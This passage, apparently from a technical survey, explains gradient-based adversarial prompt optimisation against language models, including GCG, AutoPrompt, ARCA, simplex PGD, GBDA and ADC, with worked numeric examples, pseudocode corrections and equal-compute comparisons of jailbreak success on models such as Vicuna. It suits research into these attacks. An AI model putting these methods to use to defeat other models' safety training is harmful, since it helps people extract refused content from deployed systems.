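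### How well the estimate predicts real losses

*Faster-GCG* reports an agreement of only 0.044 between predicted and true rankings. The test had one adjustable token, so interactions between tokens can't explain the poor agreement. Li and colleagues ran a 100-step search on a language model. Every ten steps, they measured the true loss of the 64 tokens with the best estimates and compared the two rankings. Both rankings run from 1 to 64, so their measure of agreement equals an ordinary rank correlation. With 640 pairs, a correlation of 0.044 could be due to chance.

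This result is weaker evidence against the estimate than it looks, because the test included only tokens already selected from the whole vocabulary using the gradient. The gradient might separate promising tokens from poor ones well but still fail to rank the best 64. The 640 pairs also seem to come from a single search.

*ADAPT* tested a wider range of tokens. It searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For 50 features, it drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which increased the activation. Improvements were almost equally common at every rank within that group, but the largest were concentrated near the top. When it drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better estimates produced more improvements.

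These results suggest that the gradient is a coarse filter that occasionally finds an exceptional token. In the same experiment, some tokens improved the prompt even though their estimates were among the worst, and most of these were punctuation or formatting.

### A model with misleading gradients

Someone can also design a model so that its gradients mislead an attacker. This is possible because a small change to a function's values can greatly change its slope. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 1.

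In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) kept gradient-based analysis from revealing which words a classifier relies on. They trained a small network to give every answer the same score while producing large gradients at chosen words. They merged it with a BERT classifier by putting the two sets of weights side by side and adding the outputs. The small network dominates the merged model's gradient but has almost no effect on its prediction, because it adds the same amount to every answer's score.

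In one version, the large gradients were at stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). The merged model was 92.2% accurate on film reviews, compared with 92.7% for the original. Across versions, the merged and original models gave the same prediction 99% of the time on film reviews and 98% of the time when judging whether one sentence implies another.

HotFlip needed more swaps to fool the merged models. Wang and colleagues used a version of HotFlip that replaces the word with the largest gradient first, so when the large gradients were at the first word of the review, it usually wasted its first swap there. One swap had been enough to fool the original model on 31.7% of reviews, but 31.4% now needed two. When the large gradients were at stop words instead, HotFlip tried to replace all the stop words before it reached the words that mattered. When Wang and colleagues also trained the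 original classifier to have small gradients, HotFlip needed an average of 6.6 swaps on reviews and 5.5 on sentence pairs.

This attack works mainly by making HotFlip swap tokens at the wrong positions. Measuring the true loss of swaps at many positions should show that replacing stop words achieves little, although the misleading gradient could still lead to poor candidates at the positions that matter.

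### AutoPrompt tests candidates at one position

The simplest correction is to use the linear estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model to choose from it. The trigger search of Wallace and colleagues already does this. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, adapts that search to change only one position per gradient. It uses one batch of training examples to shortlist $k$ tokens and another to test them, so that a token isn't chosen just because it suits the examples used to shortlist it. For one example, this takes one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, then $k$ forward passes to test the candidates.

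Shin and colleagues tried candidate sets of 10 and 100 tokens on film reviews. The language model RoBERTa classified each review as positive or negative by filling in a blank after it. With the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

Testing each shortlisted token keeps the search from choosing one that has a good estimate but a high loss, though it can't recover a good token that never reached the shortlist.

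### ARCA averages the gradient

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, improve the shortlist itself. Their method, ARCA, also works on one position at a time. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the current token, it puts $m$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$ at that position, measures the gradient at each, and scores a candidate $b$ by the average:

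$$\frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_b^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{v_j}} L .$$

It then tests the $k$ best candidates exactly, as AutoPrompt does. The $m$ gradients can be computed in one batch, but this still takes as much computation as $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. The exact tests add $k$ forward passes.

Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces noise and describes the loss better across the whole vocabulary. A quadratic loss shows how this can work. Its gradient changes at a constant rate, so the average of the gradients equals the gradient at the average of the $m$ embeddings. The second-order error then depends on a candidate's distance from that average instead of its distance from the current token. If the current token and the candidate are both random draws from the vocabulary, the average second-order term shrinks by a factor of

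$$\frac{1 + 1/m}{2} .$$

The factor is 1 with one random token, so there is no benefit, and 0.56 with eight. It never falls below one half. In the earlier example of four tokens in a plane, averaging over all four tokens reduces B's lead over A from 2.0 to 0.83, but the linear score still wrongly ranks B above A.

Jones and colleagues report that averaging gradients over random substitutions worked better in practice than using the current token alone. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* also does this averaging and reports that, in its tests, it was one of the two most important parts of the method.

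ARCA makes another correction because it searches for a prompt and the model's output together. When it changes an output token, the gradient reflects how that token affects later tokens, but doesn't include how likely the token is after the preceding text. For the last output token, this part of the gradient is zero because no tokens follow it. ARCA therefore takes the missing probabilities from a forward pass, which gives them for the whole vocabulary at once.

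### GCG samples swaps across all positions

AutoPrompt and ARCA spend all their tests on one position, which may already hold a good token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, spreads the tests out:

1. Compute the gradient at every adjustable position with one forward and one backward pass.
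2. At each position, keep the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw $B$ single swaps at random, choosing a position and then one of its $k$ tokens each time.
4. Measure the true loss of each swap and make the one with the lowest loss.

The attacker chooses a fixed target sequence, and the loss is the cross-entropy of that sequence given the optimised tokens. The published algorithm makes whichever of the $B$ swaps gives the lowest loss, even if that loss is higher than before the swap.

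With 20 adjustable tokens and $k = 256$, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps. The usual batch size is $B = 512$, so GCG tests about a tenth of them at each step, or roughly 26 per position. Over 500 steps, it runs 256,000 tests.

| Method | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update | Swaps tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, greedy | 1 | 1 | none |
| AutoPrompt | $1 + k$ | 1 | $k$, at one position |
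| ARCA | $m + k$ | $m$ | $k$, at one position |
| GCG | $1 + B$ | 1 | $B$, across all positions |

These figures are for one text, so a search over a batch of texts multiplies them by the batch size.

With the same number of tests per step, GCG made a language model produce the exact target sequence in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues describe the choice of positions as the only difference between the algorithms, and were surprised by how much it mattered.

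### Getting more out of each gradient

GCG discards much of the information in the gradient. It chooses positions uniformly at random, and it is as likely to test the 256th token on a shortlist as the first.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) found that, over 1,000 steps, the swaps GCG selected usually replaced a token whose own gradient entry was positive. HotFlip's full formula predicts this, because it subtracts the old token's entry, so replacing a token with a high entry gives a better score. The paper therefore tests swaps only at positions with positive entries. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, though, because adding the same vector to every embedding and correcting for it in the next layer would change the sign of some entries without changing the model's output or the difference between any two tokens.

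The 2026 revision of *Faster-GCG* reorders each of GCG's shortlists with a penalty on distance, tests higher-ranked tokens more often, and skips any text it has already tested. Li and colleagues tried different combinations of these changes on Llama 2, with 64 tests per step for 500 steps. The last column shows the lowest loss reached, averaged over 100 prompts.

| Distance penalty | Prefers higher ranks | Skips repeats | Loss |
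|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.350 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.309 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.347 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.563 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.268 |

Preferring higher-ranked swaps helped only when the distance penalty had already improved the ranking. Without the penalty, the loss was almost the same as for plain GCG, which fits the near-zero agreement between the estimate's ranking and the true one. Skipping repeats was essential. A search that favours the top ranks probably returns to the same few swaps far more often than plain GCG, which repeats only about 6% of its tests.

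The penalty only reorders tokens already shortlisted by gradient, so it can't recover a nearby token left off the shortlist. The loss also varied with the penalty's strength. It was 0.268 at the chosen strength of 10, 0.317 at 3, and 0.307 at 30.

### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient. A language model produces a vector of internal activations at each token it processes. Ciosek and colleagues fitted a linear map from these activations to the gradient, using 16,640 examples based on texts from earlier GCG searches. Their version of GCG uses the predicted gradient to make its shortlists, then tests candidates against the true loss as before.

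They also used predicted gradients in ten-step PGD on embeddings, without converting the result back to tokens. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | PGD, true gradient | PGD, predicted | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 18.7 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.3 | 15.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

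The PGD and GCG figures aren't directly comparable, because PGD didn't have to produce real text and the sets of prompts differed slightly. Comparisons within each method show that prediction errors badly weakened PGD, which follows the gradient directly and can accumulate errors over ten steps. They made no clear difference to GCG, which checks every swap before making it. The two methods used separately fitted predictors, so differences in the predictors' accuracy could explain part of this contrast.

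The predicted gradient made GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast, which is a larger speedup than the number of passes would suggest. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, computing the gradient accounts for less than 1% of a GCG step with 512 candidate swaps tested. The runs may have tested far fewer swaps per step, or the backward pass may have been unusually slow in the implementation used. The attacker also has to fit a new predictor for each model, which is worthwhile only for a large number of attacks.

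### Does the gradient matter once candidates are tested?

If GCG works just as well with an approximate gradient, it might work without one. An attacker could draw 512 swaps at random, measure their losses and keep the best.

How well this works depends on how rare good swaps are. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible swaps. A random batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the best 1%, but only a 5% chance of including one of the best 64. Even if the gradient is so poor that only 6 of those 64 reach GCG's shortlists, GCG has a 45% chance of testing at least one of them, nine times the chance with random search.

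The gradient adds nothing if the attacker can test every token. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses GCG in an experiment with a vocabulary of only two tokens, so a shortlist of two would include the whole vocabulary. The gradient has an effect only if the shortlist is limited to one token.

The most direct comparison supports those who doubt that the gradient helps much. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* searched for prompts that match a given image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts fit together. Random search and GCG each tested 512 swaps per step. Both found a good prompt within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly. GCG was among the best methods at raising the CLIP score, but the images generated from its prompts were about as close to the originals as those from random search. The paper raises but does not answer the question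 of why the gradient made so little difference.

CLIP may be an easy case, because many different words can describe something in a picture. The film-review triggers in the previous section, where random sampling did nearly as well as the linearised search, may be another. Making a language model produce an exact sequence could depend on much rarer swaps.

Ciosek and colleagues tried random text on language models, and it succeeded far less often than GCG wherever GCG succeeded on a substantial share of prompts. But they drew only one random text per prompt and tested no alternatives, so their result shows that searching helps but doesn't show that the gradient does.

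*ADAPT* provides a fairer test on a language model, although its objective is an internal activation rather than an output. It compared GCG with BEAST, which needs no gradient because it extends the prompt with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56.4% of 486 features. It did better on features from the model's early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead on the last ones. ADAPT's own method starts with a search like BEAST's, then mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps to which the model assigns high probability. It beat GCG on 70.4% of features.

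Running more tests per step also reduces the benefit of a better ranking. With 64 tests per step, the changes in *Faster-GCG* lowered plain GCG's loss on Llama 2 from 0.350 to 0.268. With 512 tests, they lowered it only from 0.247 to 0.244. The extra tests also increased the time per attack from 7 minutes to 49.

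## Can the descent run on token probabilities instead of embeddings?

The descent can run on token probabilities if the attacker lets each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. This continuous relaxation replaces the one-hot vector at position $i$ with a vector $p_i$ of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, with one weight for each token in the vocabulary. All such vectors form the probability simplex, whose corners are the one-hot vectors. For a vocabulary of three tokens, the simplex is a triangle.

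The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$e(p_i) = \sum_j p_{ij}\, e_j = p_i^{\top}E .$$

With weights of 0.5 on "good", 0.3 on "fine" and 0.2 on "dull", the weighted average of the embeddings in the earlier three-word vocabulary is (0.48, 0.45), which is not the embedding of any word. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) calls such mixtures soft tokens and uses them to generate text rather than to attack a model. The possible mixtures fill the convex hull of the embeddings, so an attacker who changes only the weights can't leave that hull, as they could by moving an embedding freely.

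The gradient with respect to the weights is $Eg$, which HotFlip also uses to score swaps. A relaxed search can move part of the way towards another corner of the simplex instead of jumping there as HotFlip does. With the step size of 0.2 that left nearest-neighbour projection stuck on "fine", one step and a projection back onto the simplex give weights of 0.88 on "fine" and 0.12 on "dull". The next step starts from that mixture, so short steps add up, as they do in PEZ.

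### The discretisation gap

The attacker still has to convert the final weights into real text, usually by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position. That token's one-hot vector is the corner of the simplex nearest to the weight vector $p$, because the squared distance from $p$ to the one-hot vector of token $k$ is $\|p\|^2 + 1 - 2p_k$. But its embedding may not be the one nearest to the weighted average of the embeddings. For example, weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on "good", "fine" and "dull" give an average embedding of (0.18, 0.41), which is closest to "fine", but the conversion picks "dull".

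The discretisation gap is the rise in loss when real tokens replace the mixtures. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rises sharply if the attacker optimises freely over the simplex and then converts the result to tokens. They attribute this to dense mixtures, which spread their weight over many tokens and so lie far from every corner. For example, an even mixture of ten tokens is 0.95 from the nearest corner, while a two-token mixture weighted 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.14 away.

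A mixture of tokens can reach a lower loss than the best single token only because the loss is nonlinear in the weights. In the earlier example of cycling between "fine" and "dull", a relaxed search would settle at the low point between them, and neither word alone would give the attacker a loss that low.

Converting every position at once can make matters worse. Suppose again that an attacker wants a negative verdict, and that "not good" and "so bad" both work. If the first position has 51% of its weight on "not" and 49% on "so", and the second has 51% on "bad" and 49% on "good", the result is "not bad", which is positive.

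*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tested continuous inputs on a harmless task, making a model answer in German. With 20 freely optimised vectors, Gemma 2 2B did so on 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 28. The paper's token search did worse, and it concludes that the restriction to real tokens limits the method. These vectors could leave the convex hull of the token embeddings, so the result doesn't show what mixtures of tokens alone could do.

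### One step of PGD on the simplex

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, run PGD on the weights. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and move the weights against it.
2. Project each position's weights back onto the simplex.
3. Sharpen any mixture that is still too even, with a second projection.
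4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, and run the model on that text.
5. Save the text if its loss is the lowest so far.

The next iteration continues from the mixtures rather than the text, and the search returns the saved text when it ends. A large gap between the mixtures and the text can therefore waste many iterations, but the attacker always knows the true loss of the returned text. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

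Take one position with the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an invented gradient of (−3, −2, 1) and a step size of 0.1. The gradient step gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), which adds up to 1.4. The simplex projection finds the closest point whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount $\psi$ from every entry and setting any negative result to zero:

$$p_j = \max(s_j - \psi,\ 0), \qquad \psi = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{\rho}\mu_j - 1\Big).$$

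Here $s$ is the vector after the gradient step, $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are its entries in descending order, and $\rho$ is the number of entries that stay positive. To find $\rho$, the algorithm computes, for each $i$, the amount it would have to subtract from every entry if only the $i$ largest stayed positive, and checks whether $\mu_i$ exceeds that amount.

| Entries kept | Amount to subtract | Smallest entry kept | Does it stay positive? |
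|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.1 | no |

So $\rho = 2$ and $\psi = 0.15$, and the result is (0.65, 0.35, 0). Dividing every entry by 1.4 would also make them add up to 1, but it would leave 0.07 on "dull", whereas subtraction removes weak tokens. This effect is strong at the start of a search, because an even mixture of 65,000 tokens gives each one a weight of only 0.000015, and a small step can push most of these weights below zero.

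The 2024 pseudocode leaves out the brackets in the formula for $\psi$. Read literally, it would subtract −0.35 in this example and return (1.15, 0.85, 0.45). Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) print the formula correctly in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*.

### Sharpening the mixture

The second projection uses the Gini index, a measure of how evenly a mixture spreads its weight:

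$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

The Gini index is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/n$ for an even mixture of $n$ tokens. Geisler and colleagues call this step the entropy projection because the index belongs to a family of entropy measures.

All the mixtures of $n$ tokens with a given Gini index $G$ lie on a sphere (a circle when $n$ is 3, and a pair of points when $n$ is 2). Its centre $c$ is the even mixture of those tokens, and its radius is

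$$R = \sqrt{1 - G - \tfrac1n}.$$

To reach the target, the projection moves the weights along the line from the centre until they are at distance $R$. The weights (0.65, 0.35, 0) are positive for two tokens, so the centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their Gini index is 0.455. With a target of 0.3, the radius $R$ is $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$, but the weights are only 0.212 from the centre. Multiplying that distance by 2.108 gives about (0.816, 0.184, 0), whose Gini index is 0.3.

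With more than two tokens, the stretch can produce a negative weight. For example, stretching (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives about (0.801, 0.240, −0.040). Projecting this back onto the simplex gives (0.780, 0.220, 0), whose Gini index of 0.343 is still above the target. Geisler and colleagues accept this because the search repeats the projection at every iteration. In this example, a second application reaches the target exactly.

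The condition that decides when to stretch looks reversed in the 2024 pseudocode. It returns the mixture unchanged if $R \ge \|s - c\|$, but mixtures inside the target sphere are the ones that need sharpening. The printed rule would leave (0.65, 0.35, 0) unchanged and *soften* (0.95, 0.05, 0) to (0.816, 0.184, 0). The appendix of the 2025 paper repeats the condition, although its text says the projection keeps the weights "close" to one-hot vectors, which requires the opposite inequality.

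The error may be only in the printed version, but it could affect anyone who works from the paper. For *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) found no public PGD code to compare against, so they wrote their own by following the published instructions. They don't mention the condition.

### How much the parts of PGD contribute

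Geisler and colleagues also relax the length of the text. Each position gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the attack adds $\log(m_i m_j)$ to the score that controls how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. When both numbers are 1, the score doesn't change. As $m_i$ approaches 0, the other positions stop attending to the token at position $i$, which in effect deletes it.

The additions were tested on Vicuna 1.3 7B, a language model. The figures are the mean token-forcing loss (the cross-entropy of a fixed target sequence) and its standard error.

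| Flexible length | Entropy projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| yes | no | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| yes | yes | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

Each addition lowers the loss by 0.007, which is less than one standard error. By Geisler and colleagues' formula, a loss of 0.092 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91 for the whole target sequence, and 0.078 to about 0.92. The ablation doesn't include the entropy projection with a fixed length. They conclude that the choice of relaxation accounts for most of the improvement over GBDA, an earlier relaxed attack, and that the additions can help further.

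The simplex projection may already cause much of the sharpening. In a run on one prompt with Falcon 7B Instruct, the average number of tokens with positive weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to 10. Ten tokens at each of 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ texts, and Geisler and colleagues report that the search sometimes runs for many iterations before it finds a better one.

In the 2025 paper, the entropy projection grows stronger over the first 100 iterations. After that, its strength rises and falls with the learning rate in 60-step cycles and also depends on the current gap between the relaxed loss and the real text's loss. If 100 iterations pass without a better text, the search restarts from the one-hot vectors of the best text so far or, half the time, from a promising text found for another prompt in the batch. A restart briefly eliminates the gap, because each mixture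 is then a single real token.

### One gradient under four update rules

Other relaxed attacks use the same average embedding but update the weights differently. The table shows how four update rules change the starting weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), given the gradient (−3, −2, 1) and a step size of 0.1.

| Rule | "good" | "fine" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, simplex projection only | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0 |
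| Gradient step on softmax scores | 0.519 | 0.296 | 0.185 |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | 0.552 | 0.300 | 0.148 |
| Gradient step, then keep the top two | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0 |

The table shows which rules remove tokens and which only reduce their weights. It doesn't show which rule is fastest, because a step size of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing under each one.

### GBDA searches for a distribution of texts

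Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, treat the weights as probabilities from which to draw real tokens. Their method, GBDA, gives every token at every position an unrestricted score $\Theta_{ij}$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{ij})}{\sum_v \exp(\Theta_{iv})} .$$

The aim is to make the *average* loss of texts drawn from these probabilities as low as possible. This aim has no discretisation gap, since an average can't be lower than the best text that goes into it. But drawing a token has no derivative, so GBDA replaces the draw with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax:

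$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)} .$$

The $g_{ij}$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest $\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij}$ gives an exact sample from $\pi_i$. The softmax approximates that choice more closely as the temperature $T$ falls. For noisy scores of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.5, a temperature of 1 gives the mixture (0.56, 0.31, 0.13), and 0.1 gives (0.998, 0.002, 0.000).

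In each of 100 iterations, GBDA draws ten such samples, averages their gradients and updates the scores. To edit an existing text, it starts with a score of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for all others. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives the original token a probability of 76% or 98%, respectively. Because the samples are mixtures, the attacker can add any differentiable penalty to the loss. Guo and colleagues add one for text to which a language model assigns a low probability and another for loss of meaning. In one sentence pair, the attack replaced "a living desert camel" with "a living desert animal", which changed the model's answer from contradiction to entailment.

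A text drawn from the optimized token probabilities may not fool the classifier, so after the descent GBDA draws up to 100 texts and tests each, stopping when one succeeds. On news stories, GBDA cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

A low temperature makes each *sample* nearly one-hot but, as Geisler and colleagues point out, doesn't sharpen the underlying probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely at each of 20 positions, every sample can be close to real text while the distribution still covers about a million texts. Testing 100 of them is enough if most work, which is plausible when the goal is to make a classifier give any wrong label. Testing 100 is less likely to be enough when the goal is an exact target sequence and only a few of the texts produce it.

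As with the GPT-2 triggers, the finished text may split into different tokens when retokenized. For example, "jui" and "cy" may become "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. The 2025 version of PGD avoids the problem by converting each candidate to text and back to tokens before measuring its loss.

*GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that read images and text, still uses the Gumbel-softmax and, at the end, takes the most probable token at each position.

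### Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies the weights

Biswas and colleagues use an update that can't leave the simplex. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then divides by the total:

$$p_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j \exp(-\eta\, G_j)}{\sum_v p_v \exp(-\eta\, G_v)} ,$$

where $G_j$ is now the gradient with respect to weight $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size. In the example, the factors are 1.35, 1.22 and 0.90. A positive weight multiplied by a positive factor stays positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1, so no separate projection is necessary. Biswas and colleagues show that the division is itself a projection if the attacker measures distance with the KL divergence, which compares probability distributions.

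The distance penalty from the comparison of HotFlip and nearest-neighbour projection explains how this differs from PGD. Both updates minimise the linear estimate plus a penalty for moving, over the whole simplex:

$$\text{PGD: } G^{\top}p' + \frac{\|p'-p\|^2}{2\alpha}, \qquad \text{exponentiated: } G^{\top}p' + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)}{\eta} .$$

Without a penalty, PGD and exponentiated gradient descent would both jump to the corner with the lowest gradient entry, as HotFlip does. The KL penalty discourages adding weight to a token that currently has almost none. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.999 and a gradient of 0, and a much better one has a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of −3. With a step size of 0.1, PGD raises the better token's weight to 0.151 in one step. Exponentiated gradient descent raises it to only 0.00135, and takes about 23 steps to reach one half if the gradient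 stays the same. Because exponentiated gradient descent multiplies the weights, it can never raise one that is exactly zero.

The multiplicative rule removes no tokens by itself, so Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss to control how concentrated the mixtures become. One is equivalent to $-\log$ of the largest weight, which falls as the weight concentrates on a single token. The other subtracts the mixture's entropy, which lowers the loss when the weight is spread out. Both have the same coefficient, which grows from 0.00001 to 0.001 during the search. For a mixture of two tokens, the sum of the terms as printed is lowest when the larger weight is about 0.78, so it doesn't push the mixture all the way to a single token.

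In their experiment on Llama 2, the largest weight at each position was much higher with both terms than with neither. They didn't test the terms separately. The sharpening probably comes from the first term, or their code may use the opposite sign for the entropy. As in PGD, each iteration also converts the mixture to text, measures the true loss and keeps the best text so far.

Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update converges when the gradient changes smoothly enough and the steps are small. The proof doesn't cover the version they ran, which uses Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. The proof also applies only to the relaxed loss, so a search could converge and still leave a large gap between that loss and the loss on discrete tokens.

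### ADC reduces the number of tokens as the attack succeeds

Hu and colleagues' method, ADC, starts with dense mixtures and gradually allows fewer tokens at each position. After each gradient step, it keeps the $S$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero and divides those it kept by their sum. With $S = 2$, the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.615, 0.385, 0). Hu and colleagues found that this works well and is simple to compute, although the result isn't the closest permitted point.

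The limit depends on how well the relaxed attack is doing:

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens that the model predicts wrongly}) .$$

| Wrong predictions | Tokens allowed per position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 11 | 59,874 |

With a vocabulary of 32,000, eleven errors impose no limit. When $S$ isn't a whole number, ADC gives some positions one more token than others. For $S = 1.2$ and 20 positions, it allows two tokens at four randomly chosen positions and one at the other sixteen. A count of errors can't give 1.2, since $S$ would jump from 1 with no errors to 2.7 with one. Elsewhere the paper writes $S = \exp(\text{loss})$, which would change smoothly, so it isn't clear which rule the experiments used.

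ADC updates the weights directly because Hu and colleagues expect a softmax to trap the search. The derivative with respect to a softmax score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta_j} = p_j\Big(G_j - \sum_v p_v G_v\Big),$$

so a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient, however useful it might be. In the example of the better token with a weight of 0.001, a step of 0.1 on the softmax scores raises its weight only to 0.0010006. Under ADC or PGD, a token with zero weight still has its full gradient and can return at the next step. The objection is weaker when the search starts from an even mixture. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) does this with a softmax relaxation, which it uses to reconstruct an unknown prompt from a model's outputs.

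ADC also uses a step size of 10 and a momentum of 0.99, so each update carries over most of the previous one. Hu and colleagues chose such large values to help the search escape poor solutions. These values matter most once $S$ reaches 1 and the search has to move from one real token to another. Without momentum, the search would then be equivalent to the one-hot projection described earlier, which swaps a token only if the predicted reduction exceeds the reciprocal of the step size. With a step size of 10, that threshold is 0.1. A step size of 0.1 would raise it to 10, and the search would probably stall.

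Like PGD, ADC converts its mixtures to text at every step and tests the result. It stops as soon as a text succeeds, so the mixtures don't have to become one-hot.

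## Which method reaches lower loss on language models at equal compute?

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues compared their simplex PGD with GCG and GBDA, giving each method equal time. They used the attacks to try to make Vicuna 1.3 7B comply with requests it would normally refuse, and judged success by pattern matching on the model's reply.

| Method | Success after 60 seconds | Iterations per second | Iterations in 60 seconds |
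|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 | 1,692 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 | 18 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 | 1,758 |

GCG's iterations are slow because each one tests hundreds of swaps. Each iteration changes only one token, so GCG reached 83% after about 18 swaps. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, a PGD iteration is equivalent to four forward passes. By that count, PGD did the equivalent of about 6,800 forward passes in a minute, while GCG, with 256 candidates per step, did about 4,700. PGD therefore used roughly 1.5 times as much computation in the same time, although GCG's published speed is too heavily rounded to give an exact ratio.

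PGD's time of 60 seconds per prompt is also an average. Geisler and colleagues ran PGD on 25 prompts at once and divided the elapsed time by 25, so the whole batch took 25 minutes. A single PGD run would leave much of the graphics processor idle, so an attacker with only one prompt would wait longer than a minute for the same result. GCG gains less from running prompts together, because the candidates for one prompt already form a large batch. Averaged time is a fair measure for someone who needs hundreds of attacks, for example to train a model against them, but it understates how long one attack takes.

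The processor's 40 GB of memory limited GCG to 256 candidates per step on Vicuna and 160 on two Falcon models, compared with the usual 512. Testing fewer candidates makes each step faster but less likely to find a good swap. With 512 candidates, GCG would have completed only about nine steps in the minute, so the lower limit may have helped it in such a short run, though it could have hurt in a longer one.

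The difference between 87% and 83% is small enough to be due to chance, since the benchmark had only 100 prompts. PGD also had an advantage in tuning, because Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations of it on Vicuna, using 50 of the prompts, and describe no such search for GCG. They base their larger claim, that PGD is up to ten times as fast as GCG, on how quickly the probability of the target sequence rose during the runs. GBDA's result is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison, because GBDA ran for as many iterations as PGD and had twice as many tuning trials.

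### Counting operations instead of seconds

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave every method the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. This removes the need to average over parallel runs. They estimated the cost of each pass through the model as

$$\text{forward} = 2N(i+o), \qquad \text{backward} = 4N(i+o),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, $i$ the number of input tokens and $o$ the number of output tokens. A backward pass therefore counts as exactly two forward passes, and a method that never computes a gradient pays only for its forward passes.

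Each attack had a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs to optimise 15 tokens towards a target of 10 tokens. If $N$ is 7 billion and the input contains only these 25 tokens, one forward pass takes $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, so the budget covers about 286,000 passes. GCG with 512 candidates could run about 550 steps, and PGD about 71,000 iterations. ADC optimises 16 copies of the prompt at once by default, so it could run about 4,500 iterations. Chat formatting around the prompt would reduce all three numbers by the same proportion.

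PGD and GCG can take different amounts of time at equal FLOPs, because PGD has to run its 71,000 iterations one after another, while GCG can test its 512 swaps together. The FLOP formula also leaves out work outside the model's layers, such as sorting the whole vocabulary for the simplex projection at every position in every iteration. A fixed FLOP budget allows more steps on a smaller model. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the benchmark, allows more than three times as many steps as a 7-billion-parameter model, which may be one reason most methods reached their lowest loss on it.

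### Forcing random sequences

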